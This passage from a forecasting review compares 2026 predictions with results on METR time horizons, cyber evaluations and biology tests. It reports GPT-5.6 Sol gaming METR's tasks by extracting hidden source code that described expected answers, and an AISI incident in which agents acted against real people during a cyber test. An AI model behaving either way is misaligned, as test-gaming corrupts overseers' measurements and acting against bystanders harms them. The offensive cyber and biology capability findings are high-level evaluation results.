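- Two months at the faster rate equal about 8.6 months at the old one.
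- If the time horizon doubles every three months, 8.6 months is 2.86 doublings.
- Starting from 12 hours, 2.86 doublings give 87 hours.

Small changes to these steps change the result a lot. Anthropic also calculated how much faster the index had risen since Claude Opus 4.5, and got 1.86 times instead of 4.28. Applied to the same two months, that speed-up gives 28 hours. The analyst estimated from Anthropic's graph that the jump equalled about six months of normal progress, which would give 48 hours. The faster rate comes from just two models, and Anthropic warned that it had few benchmarks hard enough to place Claude Mythos Preview precisely. The analyst thought the jump was probably an outlier.

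They also disagreed about Anthropic's own tests of AI research skills. Claude Mythos Preview had passed two of the three thresholds that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. The second analyst concluded that the model's time horizon was probably above 40 hours. Donahue thought these tests were too narrow to compare with METR's, and noted that Anthropic did not consider the model close to replacing its research staff.

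Both predictions appear to predate METR's figure. Donahue described METR's score as still unknown on a page dated 7 April. The page also mentions a Meta model released on 8 April, so Donahue must have edited it later. The other analyst discusses Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Claude Mythos Preview, and treats the time horizon as unknown. This suggests but doesn't prove a date between 16 April and 8 May.

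### What a lower bound can confirm

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the same day.

| Prediction or result | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Donahue, straight line, 14 newest models | 16.4 hours | 2.7 hours |
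| Donahue, quadratic, 14 newest models | 16.1 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Donahue, quadratic, all 19 models | 27.1 hours | 4.3 hours |
| Extrapolation from Anthropic's index | 87 hours | none |
| METR's result | at least 16 hours | 3.1 hours |

METR would have reported "at least 16 hours" for the 50% result even if the model's horizon were 30 hours, so the apparent match with Donahue's 16 hours doesn't show that this prediction was more accurate than higher ones. The lower bound does count against predictions below it, such as the 7.7 hours from one of Donahue's curves. The prediction of 87 hours is above the interval, but this is weak evidence against it because METR had so few tasks of that length.

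The 80% horizon is a better test because it falls well within the range that METR can measure. Donahue's straight line was only a fifth of a doubling too low at 80%. The quadratic was more than one doubling too low, so its agreement with the line at 50% was less reassuring than it had looked.

The 80% horizon also makes a 50% horizon of 87 hours hard to believe. For the 19 earlier models, the 50% horizon was between four and ten times the 80% horizon. The same range would put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon between 12 and 31 hours, whereas 87 hours would be 28 times its 80% horizon. METR gets both horizons from the same fitted curve, so this isn't an independent check, but Donahue's prediction was clearly the better one. METR tested an early version of the model, whereas both analysts used scores for the version Anthropic announced, which may have been stronger.

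The evidence for a trend break is stronger for Claude Mythos Preview than for Claude Opus 4.6, because Mythos Preview was well above the line through o3 and GPT-5.2 at both success rates. At the 80% success rate, it was 0.94 doublings above the line, or about six and a half months ahead of trend. That gap is still no larger than METR's usual measurement error for a single model.

### The LEAP forecast and a result that already existed

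METR published the result while the Forecasting Research Institute was running the eighth wave of its expert panel, LEAP, from 20 April to 11 May. The survey asked panellists for the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026, and showed them a baseline of 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

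Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes, which was already above the public's median forecast. The experts had expected the horizon to grow by 1.18 doublings from the baseline, and about nine-tenths of that growth had happened with more than seven months of the year left.

This apparent rapid failure is weak evidence of how well the panel judged the pace of progress after April, because most of the growth they expected over the rest of the year had happened before they were asked. METR had tested the model in March, before the survey opened, but panellists could not see the result until 8 May. The 1.5-hour baseline was correct as the best published result but outdated as a measure of what AI could do.

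From that baseline, the panel's forecasts were reasonable. The 80% horizon had doubled about every seven months between o3 and GPT-5.2. Extending that rate from 1.5 hours on 20 April gives 3.5 hours at the end of the year, which matches the superforecasters' median. METR's faster doubling times would have given about 6 hours using the rate for models since 2023, and about 11 hours using the rate for models since 2024. But those rates came from 50% horizons, and the 80% horizon had recently grown more slowly.

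Panellists could still have done better with public information. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview two weeks before the survey opened, and Donahue had published the prediction of 2.7 hours at 80%. With that prediction as the baseline instead of 1.5 hours, the same seven-month doubling time would have given about 6.5 hours at the end of the year.

The panel's longer forecast is harder to defend. When LEAP asked which year a model would first reach an 80% horizon of 8 hours, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Growing from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 takes 1.23 doublings, so the doubling time would have to rise from about seven months to at least two and a half years. The experts had also expected progress on FrontierMath to slow soon after the survey, but it did not. Even METR's slowest trend,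 the one since 2019, would reach 8 hours at the end of 2026 if extended from Claude Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours.

### Models after Claude Mythos Preview

METR did not publish a comparable horizon for the next few leading models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly estimate an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, and METR could not find an upper limit. METR described the results as consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement", partly because of additional information from Anthropic. A test that is nearly too easy for a model can't rule out a larger jump, so this is only weak evidence that the trend continued.

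OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a different problem. In METR's standard time-horizon evaluation, it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) concluded that the time-horizon estimate depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating attempts. Counting them as successes would raise the estimate, and counting them as failures would lower it, even if the model could have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

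By September, METR was relying mainly on other evidence. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 using Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, and ran only a few tests of its own. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 in a similar way and judged it a "substantial step" above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because it did well in a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. None of these assessments gives a figure in hours that could be used to check a forecast.

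The November update by Kinniment and colleagues brought back the time horizon. Faisal lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that can complete a task the length of a working week. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months is close to the one *METR Time Horizons* calculated at the start of the year. *METR Time Horizons* also predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, as developers ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model learns from trial and error. That slowdown had not appeared by November.

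The update also included work that is harder to grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks with a clear, checkable result.

Some analysts fill the gaps in METR's record by converting capability index scores into time horizons, as Donahue did. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with data on how AI performs inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the November rate. These gaps are a strong reason not to treat a forecast of METR's horizon as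 a forecast of useful work. They are weaker evidence that the conversions mispredict METR's own results, because real projects are messier than METR's tasks and METR expects horizons to vary enormously between kinds of work.

### Which forecasts are still open

The table compares the forecasts with the results published by early December, taking a working week as 40 hours.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Best published result | Status |
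|---|---|---|
| METR staff: 68% chance of over 16 hours | About 40 hours, new tasks | Happened, if the new tasks count |
| METR staff: 29% chance of over 32 hours | About 40 hours, new tasks | Happened, if the new tasks count |
| Cotra, January: median of 24 hours | About 40 hours, new tasks | Too low, if the new tasks count |
| Cotra, revised: over 100 hours | About 40 hours, new tasks | Open |
| Manifold: at least 3 hours at 80% | 3.1 hours, version 1.1 | Condition met in May |
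| LEAP: medians of 3 to 3.5 hours at 80% | 3.1 hours, version 1.1 | Public's median passed, others open |

On version 1.1 alone, the best 50% result is still "at least 16 hours", which does not establish that a model passed even the METR staff's lower threshold. The staff had allowed for an unclear result, giving about a 40% chance that their question would have no clear answer.

If the new tasks count, Cotra's January forecast was more accurate than it seemed in March. A result of 40 hours would be at Cotra's 80th percentile, which is high but not extreme. The revised forecast may now be too high. Going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or almost five months at the November rate, so a 100-hour horizon by the end of December would be well ahead of that trend.

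## Cyber security evaluations

Respondents to the AI Digest survey made their largest benchmark forecasting error on Cybench, where their forecasts were far too low. In 2026, new models also departed from published trend lines for cyber skills, which makes cyber security the strongest candidate for a trend break.

### Cybench in 2025

Cybench has 40 tasks from four professional-level "capture the flag" competitions, in which players find a weakness in a practice system and prove it by retrieving hidden text. The survey counted only unguided runs, in which a model must complete the task without a list of intermediate steps. According to Epoch AI, the best score was 35% when people made their forecasts, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the actual result was 82%.

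With 40 tasks, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap. Respondents expected the score to rise by 1.11 in log-odds, but it rose by 2.14, nearly twice as much.

Epoch AI read respondents' few dozen written explanations and found two likely causes. Some respondents had not extrapolated from past scores and only remarked that the benchmark looked hard. Many also expected developers to withhold high scores, because doing well on a hacking test would bring them more scrutiny.

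The failure to extrapolate explains only a little of the forecasting error, because Pimpale and colleagues did extrapolate and even their higher forecast for January 2026 was 66%. The belief about secrecy could explain more. The question depended on published scores, so someone who expected models to reach 80% could still have forecast 62%. But that belief can't have affected the trend line, which was nearly as wrong as the survey. The line was probably too low because it relied on scores from limited elicitation.

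Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 90% in December 2026. If their 66% and 90% forecasts lie on a straight line in log-odds, the 82% result was about six months ahead of trend. Claude Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum in April 2026, eight months before the forecast date for 90%.

### How AISI measures a cyber time horizon

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its own version of METR's time horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, and the longest should take a human expert 12 hours. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports horizons at an 80% success rate, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes.

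AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per task. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but it also lowers scores, as AISI intends. Without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. On its simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that performance would still improve with more.

The token budget had a large effect in a separate study by Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The difference is 1.76 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the 5.7-month doubling time Lyptus estimated for models since 2024. A cyber horizon in hours is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the budget.

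### From eight months to 4.7

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon doubled every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. A 16-minute horizon would grow in a year to 45 minutes at the first rate and 94 minutes at the second.

Some of this revision may come from the choice of starting date. The 4.7-month figure covers only the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Using a single dataset, Lyptus estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, a difference similar in size to the revision. But the February estimate did not depend on any one model, as the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn. The estimate is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's software horizons over the same period.

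Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview always solved all six tasks that should take an expert 8 hours or more. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

These results are good evidence that the two models were above both lines, but they can't show how far above, because AISI has only six tasks of that length and few human timings for them. If a model never fails on the longest tasks, the results also can't show where it would start to fail. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

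Help Net Security's news report *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* presented the results as faster progress than expected. The two models' results broke from AISI's trend line, but AISI had not published a forecast to compare them with. It had described its curve as a fit to past results and "not a future prediction".

### Two simulated networks

AISI also tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to take over without human help. The Last Ones imitates a 32-step attack on a company network, and Cooling Tower imitates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Both networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them.

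In its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI found that the model completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI later received a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 and never completed Cooling Tower.

Counting only complete attacks can make steady progress look sudden. A model that succeeds at each of 32 steps 90% of the time, independently of the others, would complete the whole attack in about 3% of attempts. At 98% per step, it would complete 52%. The average number of steps completed rises more gradually. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model before Mythos Preview, averaged 16 steps without ever finishing, and the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22.

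Ten attempts is also a small sample. Two equally capable models would show a gap at least as large as 6 successes versus 3 more than a third of the time. The results on The Last Ones alone are therefore not clear evidence that the newer Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 or the earlier version of Mythos Preview.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

Combining many tests reduces this problem. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including Cybench and the AISI ranges, into a capability index, using a modified version of Epoch's ECI method. It then compares models with the straight-line trend since early 2025.

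| Model | Months ahead of trend | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 to 5 |

Both intervals exclude zero, so both models were probably above the trend line by more than measurement error. This is stronger evidence than METR's 80% time horizon gave, because Mythos Preview was also about six and a half months ahead of trend there, but that gap was within the usual error for a single model. The two models' intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between them is much less certain than whether both beat the trend.

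Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from the AISI ranges and three benchmarks, ExploitGym, ExploitBench and SCONE-Bench. The three benchmarks require a model to turn weaknesses in real software into working attacks. Epoch AI had to estimate the highest possible score on some benchmarks. For example, ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its 898 weaknesses allow the kind of attack that counts as a success, so Epoch AI set the ceiling at 65%. The results barely changed with any ceiling of 50% or more.

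Epoch AI also left out some evidence in the model's favour. It could not include the three completions of Cooling Tower because AISI had not published an average number of steps, and it excluded some of Anthropic's results on real software, partly because nobody knew the maximum score. The index could therefore easily understate the jump.

### Why the gap was hard to see

Epoch AI distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview, taken from partway through its development, from the version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations on 7 April. On the cyber index, the early version was very close to GPT-5.5, and the April version was much stronger. Many people had concluded that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, which was roughly right for the early version that some testers had used.

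According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), AISI, a government tester, published an evaluation on 30 April in which GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. AISI had not yet reported results for the newer version of Mythos Preview, so a forecaster who took 68.6% as the finished model's score would have started from an outdated baseline, even though the figure was new.

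Saturation also hid the difference, because Mythos Preview was already near the maximum score on Cybench and on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 past software weaknesses. Epoch AI estimated that vague descriptions limited CyberGym scores to about 95%, and suspected that the true limit was lower. Newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym made the difference visible.

### Exploiting weaknesses and finding them

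Anthropic had claimed a leap in both vulnerability discovery (finding a weakness in software) and exploit development (turning a known weakness into a working attack). An attacker needs both, but the evidence for a leap is much better for exploit development.

Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index measure exploit development, and Anthropic's tests on real software gave similar results. Earlier models could rarely develop the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while Mythos Preview often could. Epoch AI concluded that this was a clear improvement and that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

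Some sceptics replied that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without causing a cyber catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence about capability, because the damage a model does also depends on who can use it, what its safeguards block and how quickly defenders fix their software. It is better evidence against predictions of immediate harm.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* argues that restricting access to one model gains less time than people in the policy debate assume, because another developer's model soon got similar results and the software around a model also contributes a lot. It also cites AISI's suggestion that cyber skill may be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, the cyber jump was part of a broader one, which would help explain its cause but wouldn't make it smaller.

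Much of the evidence for a jump in AI's ability to find software weaknesses comes from Epoch AI's count of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that gave organisations access to Mythos Preview to help them secure their software.

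But Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI was funding a similar effort called Daybreak. The count was 3.6 times the baseline (262% above it), and an unchanged model could have produced the same rise if organisations had searched 3.6 times as hard. Nobody has separated the effect of more searching from the effect of better models. Showing a jump in skill would require running old and new models on the same software with the same budget.

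Reports from the Glasswing partners are encouraging but inconclusive. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview on a par with elite security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of weakness. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but those models included OpenAI's. Epoch AI also cautions against treating the partners as neutral, because they had received free use of Mythos Preview.

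Some evidence suggests that earlier AI was already good at finding software weaknesses. AISLE, a start-up, says that even some small open models could recognise several of the weaknesses Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. But AISLE started with weaknesses Anthropic had already found, so this does not show that the small models would have found them in a large program on their own.

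The other comes from curl, one of the world's most heavily checked pieces of software. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on the code, so there may have been little left to find. Even a much better model would struggle to stand out on code like this, as it would on a saturated benchmark.

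A test that Anthropic runs privately comes closest to directly measuring how well models find weaknesses. A model has to find a weakness and then exploit it as fully as it can, with a crash as the lowest level of success. Claude Opus 4.8 caused a crash in 61.5% of cases, Mythos Preview in 76.7% and its successor, Claude Mythos 5, in 80%. This suggests that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.8 at finding weaknesses, but the results also depend on how well each model exploits them.

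Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's clearest advantages in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which weaknesses were serious. Both may come from its skill at exploit development, because a working exploit proves that a weakness is real. These advantages could matter a lot in practice, since people have to check what a model reports.

### What later models did to the trend

Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests. Three months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra brought another large jump. Both developers' models have scores on CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of long attack scenarios, and Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the results are comparable across developers.

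| Model | Released or announced | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 29% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 59% |

After the September result, Mythos Preview no longer looks like a one-off. Calling it one was still reasonable in August, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which came three months after Mythos Preview, was no better. The best score rose by 0.34 in log-odds between April and June and by another 0.91 between June and September. These figures are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios, but they show no sign of a plateau.

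Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The difference exaggerates how far the frontier moved, because GPT-5.6 Sol was behind Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench, so some of the gain was OpenAI catching up.

The improvement was also uneven. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and they scored almost the same on tasks about avoiding detection, at 52% and 51%. Irregular's difficulty labels did not reliably match how hard the challenges were for GPT-6 Astra, which solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but only 30% of the "Medium" ones. The overall score is therefore more informative than the scores by difficulty.

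Tests that had been hard in June soon became too easy. Alex Goryachev reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for the previous model. OpenAI therefore rebuilt the test with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on the new version. The model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, or about two-thirds of the achievable maximum if Epoch AI's 65% ceiling applies.

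Models that anyone can download were catching up too. In October, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best of them, GLM-5.3, performed as well as the best closed models had 6–7 months earlier.

AISI has less evidence from this period. In an August incident report, it disclosed that AI agents had taken action against real people during a cyber test, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It resumed most testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

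### Zero Energy

AISI's next major result came from a much harder range, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

AISI had spent five months building the range. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The result surprised well-informed people, but de Zoete stated this expectation only after the result, without a date or probability, so nobody can measure the size of the surprise. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and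 saw no evidence that the acceleration was slowing.

A set-up error made the range easier than AISI had intended by giving the models extra access to internal systems. No security team was watching the network, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The result therefore doesn't establish that the public version could break into a well-defended company. But the error is unlikely to explain the difference between the models unless GPT-5.6 Sol ran without the extra access. AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

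Zero Energy also measured time and cost, which continued to improve even though both Astra models had reached a 100% success rate. The median successful attempt took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### A single step or a faster slope

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre described the change as a step in the title of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). After a single step, forecasters would expect later models to stay about seven months ahead of the old trend line, but if the trend had become steeper, they would expect that lead to keep growing.

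A steeper trend line fits the year's results better. AISI had already shortened its estimate of the doubling time in February, before Mythos Preview, and the gains from GPT-6 Astra came only five months after Mythos Preview. General measures also showed faster progress. Epoch AI reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its general index, above the trend for reasoning models before Astra.

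A steeper trend could explain Mythos Preview's result without a sudden jump. METR estimated that AI capabilities advanced about twice as fast after October 2025 as before. If cyber skills sped up equally, the best model would have been about six months ahead of the old trend line by April 2026, close to the seven months Epoch AI measured. But METR's estimate is uncertain, and the modest gain from Mythos 5 shows that progress came in uneven jumps.

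It is still unclear how steep the new slope is, because AISI's time-horizon tasks were already too short in May and Zero Energy is a single range that the two newest models always solve. Epoch AI's index is a more direct check. If GPT-6 Astra is well over seven months above the line fitted before Mythos Preview, a single step in April can't explain the gap.

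## Biology evaluations and developers' risk levels

Forecasters mostly underestimated AI's cyber skills, but in biology they erred in both directions. In early 2025, a panel expected AI to take more than five years to match a top team of virologists on a written test, but it took a few months. Later that year, another panel expected AI to help beginners in a real laboratory much more than it did.

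### A forecast of "after 2030"

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert said 0.3%, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute also asked how the risk would change if tests in early 2026 confirmed that AI had each of 13 capabilities. The median expert raised the estimate to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

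The median respondent on the panel expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI had probably also reached another of the 13 capabilities, a strong result on long written questions about biological threats.

Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute recruited some of the experts from workshops on AI and biosecurity. The generalists had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and their risk estimates were similar to the experts'.

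### The Virology Capabilities Test

The VCT comes from SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics. Each question describes a problem in a virology experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions, which other experts reviewed without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then removed every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322. It also excluded material it judged too hazardous.

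Virologists who answered questions in their own specialities scored 22.1% on average. Several AI models did better.

| Model | Score on the whole test | Percentile among virologists |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75th |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81st |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94th |

The percentiles compare each model with virologists on the same questions, so o3 beat 94% of them on their own subjects.

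The marking explains much of why experts scored only 22%. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer earns credit only if it identifies all the true ones. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and help from colleagues. Suppose a question has five statements and a person judges each correctly 74% of the time, independently. That person gets the whole question right 22% of the time, while someone who is right about 85% of the statements scores 44%. On these assumptions, o3 scored twice as high as the average virologist because it judged individual statements about 11 percentage points more accurately.

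The official answers also reflect the consensus of only a few virologists. SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse than it had expected at identifying that consensus, while AI models were surprisingly good at it, perhaps because their training data contains the views of so many specialists. It also found a few questions on which the models consistently disagreed with the official answer. Such disagreements matter more as scores rise, because it becomes harder to tell whether the model or the official answer is wrong.

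### Whether the result was a trend break

The result was a large surprise to forecasters, but it does not count as a trend break because the test was new and the panel had no published series of scores to extend.

Testers can run older models on a new test to see how scores changed over time. When SecureBio did this, it found that the first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had released in February 2024, about ten months before the panel began answering. By October 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at the 75th percentile. If the panel had seen those two results, it would have found it hard to believe that AI needed another five years to pass the best team. The score rose by 0.43 in log-odds from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3, in about six months. Two models from different developers aren't enough to establish a rate of progress, but these scores don't suggest a sudden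 jump in the spring of 2025. SecureBio also notes that models had passed the median expert before reasoning models appeared.

Much of the error therefore came from a wrong belief about what AI could already do. Biologists may have had little chance to learn otherwise. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken the test whether a model as good as they were would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, yet none used AI in their work. These virologists were not the forecasting panel, but if the panel's biologists also didn't use AI in their work, they would have had no direct experience of the models they were judging.

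The panel may also have overestimated the virologists. According to its abstract, the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, measured the human teams only after collecting the forecasts, so respondents had to guess both the AI's score and the top team's. A forecaster who expected the best team to score 80% could have predicted o3's 43.8% exactly and still answered "after 2030". The predicted date alone therefore doesn't show whether a forecaster underestimated the AI or overestimated the virologists.

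The panel's miss also looked worse because an early version of o3 already existed while the panelists were answering. OpenAI had announced the model in December 2024.

### The risk estimate after AI passed the test

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is a judgement about a hypothetical case, and no one can check it against how often such epidemics occur. But a later survey gives some idea of whether forecasters really became five times as worried once AI had matched the virologists. In the second half of 2025, the same institute asked 77 other forecasters and experts about a similar outbreak in 2028, this time counting either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was again 0.3% (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

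The two panels had different members, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. Safeguards could also explain it. The first panel thought that if AI let half of non-experts make influenza, the annual risk would be 1.25%, but that protections on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders would bring it back to 0.4%. Another likely reason is that people had learned how AI passed the test. Respondents who imagined AI matching a top team probably pictured a much more capable system than o3 and gave their 1.5% estimate for that system. A threshold also seems less alarming when an ordinary commercial model has already crossed it.

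### A laboratory trial and its forecasts

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do physical laboratory work, which a written test can't show. The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the biosecurity filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before being assigned to a group, then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

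The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted that share.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The research team also overestimated the success rates, assuming 18.8% and 40.4% when it chose the size of the trial.

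In log-odds, the median forecast for the AI group was 1.9 too high, almost twice the size of the AI Digest survey's miss on Cybench and in the opposite direction. Chance can't explain this miss. If the true success rate had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 people with AI would have finished, but only four did. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, four or fewer would finish less than once in 200 trials. Chance could explain the miss for the internet group, because a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes almost one time in ten.

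The trial gives much weaker evidence on how far AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success. The median forecasts of 12% without AI and 27% with it imply a multiplier of 2.25. The trial's estimate was 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecast. Two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. So few people finished that the trial had only a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, and the forecasts implied a slightly smaller increase.

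Parry and colleagues found that superforecasters were the most accurate group and virologists the least, which is true of their forecasts of success rates. But the virologists' median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by only 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated a factor of 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists overestimated how often beginners would succeed, but by this estimate they came closest on the effect of AI. This is only suggestive, because there were just 17 virologists and the range is wide.

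Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, more of its members got that far. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group completed one of the core tasks, compared with 63% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, explains that the main measure can miss such gains because it required success at three hard tasks. Overall success was therefore rare, and one or two lucky people could change the result.

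### From a written test to practical help

The same generation of models helped beginners far more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues gave people with little biology experience difficult written and programming problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The AI group also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four tests that both had taken. A forecaster who expected this gain to carry over to the laboratory would have predicted a much better result than the trial showed.

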